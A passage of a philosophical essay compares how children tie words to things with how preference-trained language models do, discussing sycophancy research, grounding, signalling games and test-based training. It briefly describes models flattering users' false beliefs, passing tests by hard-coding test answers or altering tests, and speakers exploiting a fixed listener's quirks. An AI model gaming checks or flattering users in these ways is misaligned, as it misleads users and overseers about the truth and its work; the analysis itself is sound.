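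Shapira and colleagues found another reason to doubt that a model is simply hiding what it knows when it agrees with a false claim. In two smaller models, they set to zero 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported agreement with users' false claims. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the weights that support learning from such sources, about a third of those they found were ones that also supported agreement with false claims.

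A finding about one model's internal states also may not hold for another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a Gemma model represented agreement about facts and agreement about opinions in much the same way, while in a Llama model the two representations were more distinct.

### How far the comparison holds

The children in these experiments faced only a few minutes of disagreement. Nobody had spent years rewarding them for repeating other people's mistakes, and most of the approval they had received at home followed true remarks. A language model, however, has already been through preference training when it talks with a user. A fairer comparison would be with a child whose parents had praised her thousands of times for calling the shorter strip longer, but no psychologist could run that experiment. The children's resistance shows that a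 little social pressure does not override what they see, but it leaves open whether long training could.

In some models, internal states still separate true claims from false ones after preference training. This counts against the strongest version of the approval objection, which holds that ratings turn everything a model has learned into a record of what people endorse. A defender of the parity reply can argue that models, like preschoolers, sometimes keep track of the truth while saying something false.

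A critic can reply that the four-year-old had the page in front of her, while the model had what it learned from text, in which people have stated millions of times that 18 − 12 is 6. When the model detects that a user is wrong, it may be relying on what most writers say over what one speaker says, as the toddler who rejects "cat" may be relying on her family's usage over a stranger's. What the model learned from text is still a useful check on raters, but only where the text is more accurate than their opinions.

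The experiments with strips and picture books go beyond this, because nobody had told the children how long those strips were or which animal was on that page. As far as the children could tell, everyone they heard was wrong, and most of the time they still gave the right answer. The experiments with models have no equivalent case, because the researchers chose facts that the models could already state correctly, which means that the training text is mostly right about them. To match the children, a text-only model would have to reject a falsehood that its user and raters accept and that nearly all of its training text repeats.

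## How far perception explains what children's words mean

The four-year-olds with the picture books could see that their peers were wrong, but only because they already knew what "mummy" and "daddy" meant. The criticism of the parity reply therefore works only if perception helped give such words their meaning. Infants can connect words with things by watching and listening, without anyone's approval. But people also talk about things they have never perceived, as people born blind do with colours, so a speaker's own perception of a thing can't be what connects every word to the world.

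### Words that recur with things

A single scene seldom shows what a word refers to. In Quine's well-known example, a stranger hears someone say "gavagai" near a rabbit and can't tell whether the word refers to the rabbit, its ears or the grass. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested whether infants could solve this problem by combining information from several scenes.

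Fifty-five infants aged 12 or 14 months watched slides that each showed two brightly coloured shapes for four seconds. A loudspeaker played two invented words with each slide, such as "bosa" and "manu", and nothing indicated which word went with which shape. The infants saw 30 slides in less than four minutes and heard each of the six words ten times. The shape that matched a word was on the screen every time the word was played, while each of the other five shapes was there only twice on average. The infants then heard one word at a time with two shapes in view, and 46 of the 55 looked longer, on average, at the shape that matched the word.

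The parents kept their eyes shut, and nobody praised or corrected the infants, so infants can learn this much without approval. But looking at a shape is not the same as using a word for it. An infant might only expect the shape when she hears the sound, as she might expect food when she hears a spoon in a bowl. The infants could also see and hear which shape recurred with "bosa", but the experimenters had chosen that pairing.

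Real homes are much less orderly. Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, showed adults silent 40-second clips of parents talking to infants. A beep marked when the parent said a common noun or verb, and the viewers guessed the word. In 90 per cent of the clips, fewer than a third of the viewers guessed correctly. At least half guessed correctly in only 7 per cent of the clips, and in all of those the word was a noun for a kind of object, such as a bag or a horse.

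In a second experiment, viewers saw five clips for each word. Those who saw an informative clip first were right 41 per cent of the time by the fifth clip, and those who saw the same clip in the middle or at the end did worse. Order should not matter to someone who tallies everything in view, so Medina and colleagues concluded that people make one guess and keep it until a later scene contradicts it.

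Whether infants tally or guess hardly matters to the parity reply, since neither needs approval. The result for verbs matters more, because it suggests that watching explains some kinds of words better than others. *Seeking Meaning* reports that people have learned verbs and adjectives from recurring scenes in the laboratory, but also notes that such experiments are far from learning at home. The critic's best examples are therefore the names of ordinary objects.

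### A camera on a child's head

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how many such names a simple learner could pick up from one child's surroundings. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life.

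Their model consists of two neural networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, v, and the other turns an utterance into a list of the same length, u. Training makes the two lists similar if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and dissimilar if they don't. For each frame, it tries to increase

exp(v·u / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(v·uⱼ / τ) over every utterance j in the batch

where u is the utterance from that moment, v·u measures how similar the two lists are, and τ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. The result is the model's estimate of how likely the frame is to go with its own utterance. Training does the same from utterances to frames.

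The formula has no term for approval. If a caregiver said "Yes, a duck", the model received another utterance containing "duck" but no reward. The formula has no term for truth either, because a correct match is whatever somebody said at that moment.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four images and took the image most similar to the word as its answer. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

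| Learner | 22 kinds of thing, in frames from the child's video | 64 kinds of object, on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same model, with utterances shuffled among the frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| The same model, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| A classifier trained on images that people had labelled | 81.6% | 90.7% |

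The shuffled version had the same frames and utterances but did little better than guessing, so the model must have learned from what was in view when people spoke. But it got more than half the answers right for only 16 of the 64 new kinds of object. Vong and colleagues also estimated that one image with a direct label was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech, so deliberate naming by another person would still help such a learner a great deal.

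In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) extended the method to three children. They used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video and trained separate models on each child's recordings. On a new test with 41 kinds of thing, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. After watching some of the videos, they suggested that the third child's models did worse because the parents were often talking about things that weren't in view.

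Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objects Before Words* that in such recordings the named object is often missing from the frame or hard to distinguish from the things around it. Their model first picks out possible objects, follows them for a short time around each utterance, and only then matches them with the words. That is closer to what infants do, since, as Burge argues, they perceive separate things before they can name them.

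Another difference is that the original model went through its recordings many times, while a child lives through each day once. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that we can't learn anything about children from these models because of such differences. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) removes this difference by training a model on the video in a single pass, in chronological order, and reports that the model still learned to connect words with things. These studies show that a child's surroundings contain enough information to learn some names without approval, but not that children learn them in the same way.

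### What the camera leaves open

Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement supported the model's success. For example, a child might turn towards a ball and pick it up, and an adult might say "ball" because the child is holding it. The model benefited from recordings of such exchanges without taking part in them. Its success is therefore evidence that learning words doesn't require approval, but it doesn't show that other people are unnecessary.

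One of its mistakes shows what those people contribute. Caregivers talked about hands mainly when the child was playing with sand, so the model connected "hand" with sand. This fit its training, where pictures of sand did go with that word, and was a mistake only because English speakers don't use "hand" that way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's words refer to anything, although it has processed millions of pictures. CLIP learns to match images with texts, and that task doesn't clearly select for states that track the world beyond what the matching requires. Vong and colleagues' model learns by the same kind of matching, so the same doubt applies to it. On this theory, a model that had only read about balls, but whose raters rewarded factual accuracy, might have a better claim to refer to balls than one that had "seen" hundreds of them.

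Critics of preference training can't easily dismiss this, because many of them rely on the same theory when they argue that approval selects for the wrong thing. To explain through perception why a child's "ball" is about balls, they need more than the link between a word and an image. They can plausibly say that the child's perceptual states already had the function of tracking objects before she learned any words. But then evolution and her earlier dealings with objects explain the connection between those states and objects, and pairing sights with sounds only attaches a word to it.

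### A blind child who looked with her hands

One blind girl understood "look" as something she did with her hands, although blind children should have trouble with "look" and "see" if seeing things gives words their meaning. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described the girl, whom they called Kelli, in *Language and Experience* (1985). She had been blind since infancy. When an adult told her to look up, Kelli, then about three, kept her head still and raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children turned their faces upwards. When an adult told her that she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. When she was then allowed to look, she ran her hands over it.

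For Kelli, who was blind, "look" meant exploring with the hands and "touch" meant mere contact. She also understood that other people see differently. If someone asked to see the back of her trousers, she turned round, although nobody had to touch them.

This case partly supports both sides. Kelli learned the difference between "look" and "touch" partly through perception, since she could feel the table with her hands. But the adults around her mostly used "look" for what people do with their eyes, which she could not perceive. Landau and Gleitman thought that the sentences a verb appears in supply some of the missing information. For example, you can look at a table, but you can't "touch at" one. A language model has access to an enormous amount of this kind of evidence.

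### What blind adults know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny examined how much people can learn about appearance without sight. They asked 20 adults blind from birth, and groups of sighted adults, to order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour.

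The result for colour is surprising because the sighted participants found colour the easiest of these features to describe in words. If blind people were relying on what others had told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people more often infer what an animal is like from its kind and habitat. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur like a mouse and a shape rather like a bird's.

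*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both thought elephants and rhinos were larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants thought bears were larger than cows. The blind participants weren't necessarily mistaken, because a dairy cow usually weighs more than a brown bear, and most sighted people know bears mainly from pictures. Agreement with sighted people measures shared belief, which may be false.

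More recent studies have also found that blind and sighted people differ most in what they know about animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups' judgements of similarity differed more for pairs such as "crow" and "dove" than for pairs such as "swamp" and "bay". *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that the groups share much of their knowledge but differ in details that reflect their experience. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people can learn size and shape by touch as well as by sight. But few people have touched every part of a large animal such as a rhinoceros, so touch can't account for everything that blind adults know about large animals.

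Colour is the hardest case for the critic. Suppose a woman who has always been blind says that her scarf is red. Unless she has a device that reads out colours, her only evidence is what other people say, and in this respect her word "red" resembles a text-only model's. Yet she is talking about the colour of the scarf, not about her friends' opinion of it. If her friends have tricked her and the scarf is green, she has said something false, even though everyone around her agreed.

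So critics can't demand an independent check for every word, but they can still say that a speaker needs one for some of her words, as this woman has for "scarf".

### Uranium, elms and experts

Sighted people are in the same position with words for things they have never encountered. Most of them, for example, know of enriched uranium only through a chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that most people also learn "democracy" and "university" through talk and social practice. On their view, a language model is one more link in such a chain.

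The American philosopher Hilary Putnam explained how such words work in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear or sell gold, but only a few need to know how to test it, and everyone else's use of the word "gold" depends on that ability.

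Deferring in this way means accepting other people's verdicts. If a jeweller tests a man's ring and tells him that it is brass, he should stop calling it gold, even though it looks the same to him. This helps the parity reply, because yielding to correction is then part of how a competent adult uses the word. But he should accept the jeweller's verdict because she has tested the metal, and if her acid is faulty, the ring may be gold after all.

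A rater in preference training may have no such test. If she has never studied chemistry, she is borrowing the word "uranium" too, and she judges answers about it by what she has heard. This doesn't break the word's chain of reference, since people who are badly informed about uranium can still talk about it. But her approval is not an expert's correction, and deferring to her can spread a misconception about uranium.

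Putnam also thought that borrowers have to know something about what they are discussing. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger knows too little to have a useful conversation about tigers. Language models easily meet this requirement in conversation, where they can say far more about uranium than most people can.

### A thousand words learned from things

Critics can accept all this and still deny that it helps a text-only model. A girl who reads about uranium already knows "metal", "heavy" and "rock", and she learned at least some of those words from things she had seen or lifted. Harnad, who devised the Chinese–Chinese dictionary example, gives this answer to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog *Skywritings*. In his view, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it names, and definitions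 can then ground other words indirectly, but they can't ground every word.

A tiny dictionary shows why:

- Zebra: a striped horse
- Striped: having light and dark lines
- Light: not dark
- Dark: not light

A child who can already recognise horses, lines and darkness can work out what "zebra" means from definitions that rely on those words, and may recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. A learner who starts with none of these words will go back and forth between dictionary entries forever. Harnad reports that in real dictionaries about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others. He thinks blind people understand what sighted people tell them by connecting it with their own experience of touch, sound and movement, not by sharing in the experience of seeing.

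This is a good account of how people come to understand new words. It explains the examples of uranium, elms and the red scarf, and it fits the fact that everyone who has learned a language had at least one sense to start from. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other.

As an argument about reference, though, Harnad's argument doesn't establish that every speaker must have direct experience of something. Definitions can't be circular for everyone, so someone in the community must have dealt with horses, but other speakers might get the word's reference from that person. Harnad can reply that a word is useless to someone who can't understand any of the words used to explain it. That may be true, but it concerns what the learner understands, not what the word refers to, and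 Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say they are not claiming that models understand language.

### Borrowing every word

Putnam did not think his account of elms and gold showed how a machine that dealt only in words could refer to things. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he imagined a machine that could talk beautifully about apples but could not perceive them. Its designers had seen apples, but he thought this connection too weak for reference, because the machine would keep talking the same way if all apples disappeared.

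If all uranium vanished overnight, a person who had never been near any would keep talking about it until she heard the news. A language model would keep talking about it until its developers next trained it on recent text, so the difference is partly one of delay. But the person would notice at once if her cups and chairs disappeared, while a text-only model would not. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that the words a model reads are more than shapes because they have a history of use that leads back to things, and that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

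A text-only learner cannot work out from its reading which side is left and which is right. It can read that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with their right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left. But all of this would still fit if it pictured the whole world in mirror image. A blind child can learn which side is left in a moment, when someone taps her left hand and says "left".

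If a word refers to whatever the people it was learned from use it for, the learner's "left" refers to left, even though the learner could never pick out that side. If reference requires some ability to pick things out, the learner's "left" doesn't refer to anything, and many of its other words may not either. The examples of uranium and elms can't show which view is right, because everyone who borrows those words can pick out many other things.

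A text-only model would face this difficulty even if nobody had rated its answers, or if its raters had approved only true ones. A model that learned from labelled photographs could find out which side is left and still learn to repeat its raters' misconceptions. Critics can therefore cite the lack of perception as a reason to doubt text-only models, but not as a reason to blame the ratings.

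## Whether practical success separates children from models

Critics who blame the ratings themselves have to show that ratings reward something other than what keeps a child's words tied to things. Their best candidate for what keeps them tied is practical success, in which an action or request achieves its aim because the world was as the speaker took it to be. Suppose a thirsty two-year-old points at a shelf and says "cup". Her father may say "Yes, cup!" because he thinks he sees one there, even if he is looking at a flowerpot. But to get a drink, she needs an actual cup as well as a father who understands her and is willing to help.

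A child who asks for a cup still depends on another person to get it. An irritated father may refuse her, and a father who knows she wants the cup every day at four o'clock may fetch it when she says "buh". But whether an object is a cup or a flowerpot doesn't depend on his goodwill.

### A game with two signals

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signals could acquire a use without prior agreement. One player, the sender, sees how things are and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, gets only the signal and has to act on it. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, study what happens when two players play this game repeatedly.

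Suppose the cup is in the cupboard or in the sink, equally often. The daughter can see which, but her father can't. She can make the sound "ba" or the sound "mo", and he then looks in one place. Both of them get the payoff in this table:

| | Cup in the cupboard | Cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Father looks in the cupboard | 1 | 0 |
| Father looks in the sink | 0 | 1 |

The sounds are not in the table because neither is worth anything in itself. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that a game of this size has two perfect solutions. "Ba" can go with the cupboard and "mo" with the sink, or the other way round.

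The players can find a solution by a very simple kind of learning. Imagine that the daughter has an urn for each place, each holding one "ba" ball and one "mo" ball. Her father has an urn for each sound, each holding one "cupboard" ball and one "sink" ball. She draws from the urn for the place where she sees the cup, and he draws from the urn for the sound he hears. They put the balls back, and if he finds the cup, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn.

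At first they succeed half the time, by luck. Suppose their first success comes when the cup is in the cupboard, she says "ba" and he looks there. The next time the cup is in the cupboard, their chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61 per cent

When the cup is in the sink, their chance drops to about 42 per cent, because "ba" now tends to send him to the wrong place. But they can then come to use "mo" for the sink. Hu and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that players in the two-place game eventually settle on one sound for each place. The players receive no praise and need not even realise that they are communicating.

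Larger games can go less well. With a third place, the table, and a third sound, "di", the players may end up using "ba" for both the cupboard and the sink, and both "mo" and "di" for the table. They then find the cup every time it is on the table but only half the time when it is elsewhere, so they succeed two times in three overall. Hu and colleagues proved that learners of this kind have some chance of settling permanently into such an arrangement. Rewarding success therefore doesn't guarantee a separate signal for each thing, even if success is all that counts.

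### When pleasing the listener pays better

Now suppose that "ba" has come to mean the cupboard and "mo" the sink, but the payoff changes. The father already has an opinion about where the cup is and no longer goes to look. The daughter gets 1 if her sound agrees with his opinion.

| Where the cup is | Where her father thinks it is | Sound that would help him find it | Sound that pleases him |
|---|---|---|---|
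| Cupboard | Cupboard | "Ba" | "Ba" |
| Sink | Sink | "Mo" | "Mo" |
| Sink | Cupboard | "Mo" | "Ba" |
| Cupboard | Sink | "Ba" | "Mo" |

The payoffs reward different sounds only when he is wrong, as with the ten questions that raters got wrong. In the game, the daughter can exploit his mistakes only if she can tell what he thinks. If she sees the cup but can't tell what he thinks, and he is usually right, she is most likely to please him by making the true sound. But if he always assumes that the cup is in the cupboard, she can please him every time by saying "ba", and the sound no longer carries any information about the cup. People often reveal what they think in the questions they ask chatbots.

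The father's approval also depends on when he judges. If he hears "mo", looks in the sink despite his doubts and finds the cup, he will probably be pleased after all. A rater who only reads an answer judges it without checking, like a father who never looks in the sink.

Hörner and Onuchic (2026) argue in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that a judge who knows only a little may still reward truth. In their basic model, an expert knows the right number, somewhere between −1 and 1, and a quack knows nothing about it. The judge has a rough measurement that narrows the number to a range. Each speaker names a number, and the judge picks one speaker. Each speaker wants only to be picked. Hörner and Onuchic apply this to people who compare two chatbots' answers.

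They prove that in the best stable outcome for the judge, the expert tells the truth. If only one number falls within her range, she picks the speaker who named it. If both do, she favours the more extreme one. Suppose her range runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the truth is 0.6, which the expert reports. She catches a quack who says −0.4. If the quack says 0.3, both numbers fall within her range, so she favours the speaker who said 0.6. Without this preference, speakers would do better by naming numbers closer to the middle, which are more likely to fall within her range.

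Approval can thus support honesty without a full check of the answer. However, the judge's range in this model always includes the truth. If raters share a misconception, their range may exclude the truth, and they would then reject the expert.

Checks can also encourage flattery if people apply them unevenly. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a company that wants a user to believe its model is as reliable in her field as in the fields it advertises. The company gains nothing from agreement itself. If she checks every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, giving answers further from her expectations than the model's own estimate, because bolder answers make the model look more precise. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, some of the best answers for the company lie closer to what she already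 believes. Checks tend to expose a less reliable model, so the company benefits from avoiding them.

This theoretical result concerns a company that chooses a policy in advance, and it doesn't establish how any actual model came to flatter people. But it shows that a critic can't simply contrast checking with approval, because what users check can depend on which answers they like. A user who looks up only the answers she dislikes will never discover that a welcome answer is false, whereas a child who drinks from what she takes to be her cup finds out whether it holds milk even when she expected it to.

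### Children who want to be understood

Psychologists have tested whether children correct somebody who has just handed them the cup. If getting the cup were all that mattered to children, they would have no reason to correct that person.

Babies persist with failed requests before they can talk. Golinkoff (1986), in *I beg your pardon?*, observed infants in highchairs at lunch, where they often needed their mothers' help to get what they wanted. When their mothers didn't understand at first, which was often, the infants tried to repair their signals, and the mothers helped them make their meaning clear. Golinkoff found the infants' persistence and creativity surprising given earlier research. But an infant who is still hungry has a reason to keep trying, whether or not she cares what her mother has understood.

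*Young Children's Appreciation of the Mental Impact of Their Communicative Signals* (Shwe and Markman, 1997) separated being understood from getting the object. Children aged 30 months asked an experimenter for something. She either understood or misunderstood the request, and the child either got the object or didn't, which made four conditions. For example, she might take a request for a ball as a request for a block but still hand over the ball. The children clarified what they meant more often when the experimenter had misunderstood, whether or not they got the object. Later work found such repairs at 18 months too. When the adult had understood but did not hand over the object, the children didn't repair the request.

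Children also adjust their signals to what a partner knows. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, 18-month-olds pointed at a hidden object's location more often when their partner did not know where it was, and they put more effort into their gestures when the partner needed the information.

These children differ from the players with the urns, who add a ball after every success, even a lucky one. A child who corrects an adult while holding the ball she asked for also wants the adult to have understood her word as she meant it. A sceptic could answer that toddlers correct misunderstandings out of habit, because misunderstandings usually end badly for them. Even so, the habit would help a child use "ball" only for balls, because she would not treat a lucky result as proof that the word had worked.

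This complicates the critic's contrast because being understood is a social outcome, though it is different from approval. An adult may understand a request and refuse it, or misunderstand it and smile. In preference training, the model receives neither a requested object, such as the cup, nor a sign of how the rater understood its words. If she misreads an answer and likes what she thinks it means, it gets the same rating as an answer she understood and liked. Being understood also can't explain everything about how symbols develop, since the home signers' gestures became systematic even though their mothers understood them poorly.

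### Learners rewarded for getting through

Researchers can reward a simulated learner for success alone, which no family could do. In *Simulated Language Learning from Communicative Goals and Linguistic Input* (Zhu, Bisk and Neubig, 2022), an artificial speaker described a photograph in English. An artificial listener, already trained on descriptions of photographs, tried to pick that photograph out of a group. The speaker gained reward for a correct choice, lost some for a wrong one, and lost a little if the listener was too unsure to choose.

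Some speakers learned only from this reward, others only by imitating correct descriptions that the listener supplied, and others from both. When the photographs in a group were similar, the speakers that had the reward led the listener to the right one 74 per cent of the time, with or without imitation, compared with 59 per cent for those that only imitated. But the speakers that learned only from the reward needed about 400,000 training steps before they improved dramatically, and their English became less fluent as their vocabulary shrank to a few words.

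Zhu and colleagues also looked at several nouns used by a simulated speaker that had learned from both signals. It applied most of them too broadly, using "horse", "giraffe" and "kite" for things of similar shape and "pizza" for things of similar texture. Toddlers do this too, and the paper cites an estimate that it affects 40 per cent of the words they use between 18 and 30 months. The evidence from the simulation is more limited because it covers only a handful of words.

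A little arithmetic shows why success puts so little pressure on a learner to be exact. Suppose there are ten kinds of thing and a learner has only five words, each covering two kinds. The listener sees the thing she means and one other thing, of a kind picked at random from the remaining nine. Her word fails to separate them only one time in nine, and the listener then guesses right half the time:

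8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18, or about 94 per cent

Doubling her vocabulary would raise her success rate by less than six percentage points. If the alternative were always the other thing her word covers, her success rate would fall to 50 per cent and a second word would be well worth learning. How finely a child must divide up the world to succeed therefore depends on which alternatives are present. For example, a child who calls every drinking vessel a cup will do well until she wants the cup and not the glass beside it.

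A listener can also understand a speaker too easily. Zhu and colleagues gave speaker and listener the same network for processing images, so things that looked similar to one looked similar to the other, and the listener could still understand a stretched word. The red lamp example has the same problem, except that there the speaker and listener share a false belief rather than a weakness in perception. The results also depended on the listener's settings, and a change of 0.05 in how confident it had to be before responding could make the difference between the best result and failure.

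Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried a similar idea without pictures. A small language model read a passage and summarised it for another model, which had to answer a question from the summary alone. The summariser's reward depended on how closely that answer matched the correct one. In some runs it also paid a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × match with the correct answer − λ × (length of summary ÷ length of passage)

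Here λ is the weight given to brevity. A model with little initial training made no progress and soon produced nonsense. A model that began with a good command of English learned to earn more reward when there was no penalty for length, but largely by copying more of the passage. Its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70 per cent. With a heavy penalty for length, it dropped small words such as "the", as in a telegram. Its grammar did not improve in any of the runs.

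The training lasted only 240 steps, so it is weak evidence about what communicative success could achieve. It bears more on the form of the summaries than on what their words mean, and it can't be evidence that success connects words to things, because the correct answers came from a dataset. Stöpler and colleagues kept the listening model fixed so that the pair would not drift from English into a private code. They mention earlier work in which a speaker drifted anyway, by exploiting quirks in a fixed listener's behaviour. So a learner can communicate successfully with a listener without using words as other people do, much as it can please a rater without telling the truth.

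### What counts as success for a text-only model

Language models work with text, so it is not obvious that they can succeed or fail at anything involving cups or cities. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts in and answers one of the islanders convincingly. It loses nothing if its advice about opening coconuts is useless and the islander goes hungry.

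Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, addresses this worry with a theory on which representations work rather like maps. The relations between points on a map mirror the relations between places. But mirroring is easy to find, because almost any pattern mirrors something if we can match them up however we like. A map represents a town only if someone's success at a task, such as reaching the station, depends on how well the two match. Researchers have found arrangements inside language models that mirror the positions of cities and the similarities between colours. Whether these represent cities and colours depends on the model's task.

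Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it succeeds as well as before if its task is to predict what people write.

He decides between these tasks by looking at what training rewarded, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do. He thinks pretraining gives a model only the task of predicting text. But raters judge answers partly on meaning, so he too concludes that preference training can give a model tasks that include tracking the truth. A system that processes only text could then represent the world, if its success at such tasks depends on internal states that match the world.

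This conclusion leaves out the raters' beliefs. In the Kraków case, raters who have not heard the news will keep approving "Warsaw". So the model might have a third task, naming the city that raters believe is the capital, and its old answer succeeds at that too. Williams is right that meaning matters to raters, but the approval objection is about whose beliefs decide which meanings are rewarded. If developers instead trained a travel assistant on whether its bookings worked out, a delegation sent to an empty ministry in Warsaw would count against the old answer, whatever raters believed.

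Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers would alter a model's internal states to fit either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and see which change improves its performance. The most useful questions would be those on which the two diverge, such as the capital of Australia, if writers mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. He describes a similar study of two older models, in which pushing their internal states away from a city's true coordinates made them worse at naming its country. But neither model had learned from human feedback, and the researchers did not compare this effect with that of changing how closely the states fit word statistics. To test the approval objection, they would also need to compare fit to the facts with fit to what raters believe.

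### Training on tests and proofs

By 2026, developers no longer relied only on raters to judge whether a model had succeeded. In programming, they can have a model write several programs for a task, run each one on test cases, and train the model to produce more programs like those that passed. In mathematics, the model can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof-checking program accepts it only if every step follows fixed rules.

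In these cases a model gets no reward for a popular mistake. Even if every rater believed a false theorem, a sound checker would reject each attempt to prove it and accept a valid proof that it was false. A program that crashes fails its tests even if an experienced programmer would admire it. So for this kind of work, a model no longer learns only what people endorse.

People still choose the tests, and those tests can reward faulty programs. Suppose developers ask for a program that identifies leap years, and test it on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that checks only whether the year divides by four will pass, although it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. If the developers add 2100 to the tests, a program that also rejects every century year will pass, although 2000 was a leap year. The stretched words pose the same problem, because practical success can expose a mistaken rule only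 when a case comes up that the rule gets wrong.

A model might also write a program that recognises the four test years and returns stored answers, which would pass without containing any rule about leap years. Developers can make this harder by hiding the tests or using new ones for each attempt, but a model that can read or alter the tests can still score at least as well as one that writes a correct rule. Proof checking has a similar weakness. A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement it received, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. If the translation accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, anything can be proved from them, and a worthless proof passes.

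An automatic test can also be an indirect form of approval. A program can mark geography answers against a list of capitals, but the list records what the person who wrote it believed. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and she still listed Warsaw, the program would repeat her mistake whenever it marked that question. Running code is different because the result depends on what the code does, not on a stored opinion about it.

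This leaves large areas without a comparable check. Mathematics, much of programming, and games and puzzles with strict rules are well covered. But there is no test for a claim about why a war started or whether a poem is good. Many claims about medicine or cooking can be tested, but only by treating patients or cooking the food, which is slow and needs someone to do it.

Proofs also don't easily meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's causal condition for referential grounding, since numbers don't cause anything. Proof checking is good evidence that training can reward correctness over opinion, but it's less clear that it connects any word to an object. Proving theorems gives a model no new contact with cups, for example. Programs meet the causal condition more easily, because a running program has effects that a test can detect.

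### Robots that learn from what they do

Robots can handle cups, as children do, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a robot body is not enough by itself. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system that could respond to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by finding a sponge and wiping up the spill. If developers connect a language model to a robot but never train the model on the results of the robot's actions, the spill has no more influence on the model's states than it would on those of a text-only model.

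Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these systems jointly on images, language, the position of the robot's joints, and recorded movements. They argue that training keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose actions "that make the world come out a certain way". A state that helps a gripper close around a cup has to fit the cup's position and shape, and a rater's opinion cannot correct the gripper's aim if it doesn't.

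That is much closer to the child's situation than a rating is, but how close depends on how the robot learned. If it learned mainly by copying movements that a person had recorded, it repeats what worked for someone else. If it tries for itself and training strengthens the attempts that work, its own successes shape its states. Even then, something has to detect the success. A sensor in the gripper can detect that it is holding an object, but not that the object is a cup, so picking up a flowerpot might also count as success. A person could label the result, but the training would then depend on a rater again. Alternatively, the task could continue until the robot has to pour milk into the object.

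A critic may add that the robot never gets thirsty, so "success" is whatever its developers decided to reward. The child's case is different because nobody had to decide that a drink would matter to her. But the theories that critics use to explain her success count learning, as well as evolution, as a source of function. They don't require a learner to have chosen its own goals or to feel anything when it achieves them.

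It is harder to say which part of a robot the success belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many systems now combine a language model with memory, tools and planning programs, and ask whether the model, one module or the whole system has states that are about things. A child learns the word "cup" while learning to hold cups, but developers usually start with a model that has already learned the word from text and pictures, then teach it to grasp. Learning to grasp could affect what the word is about only if it shaped the same internal states that the model uses to answer questions about cups.
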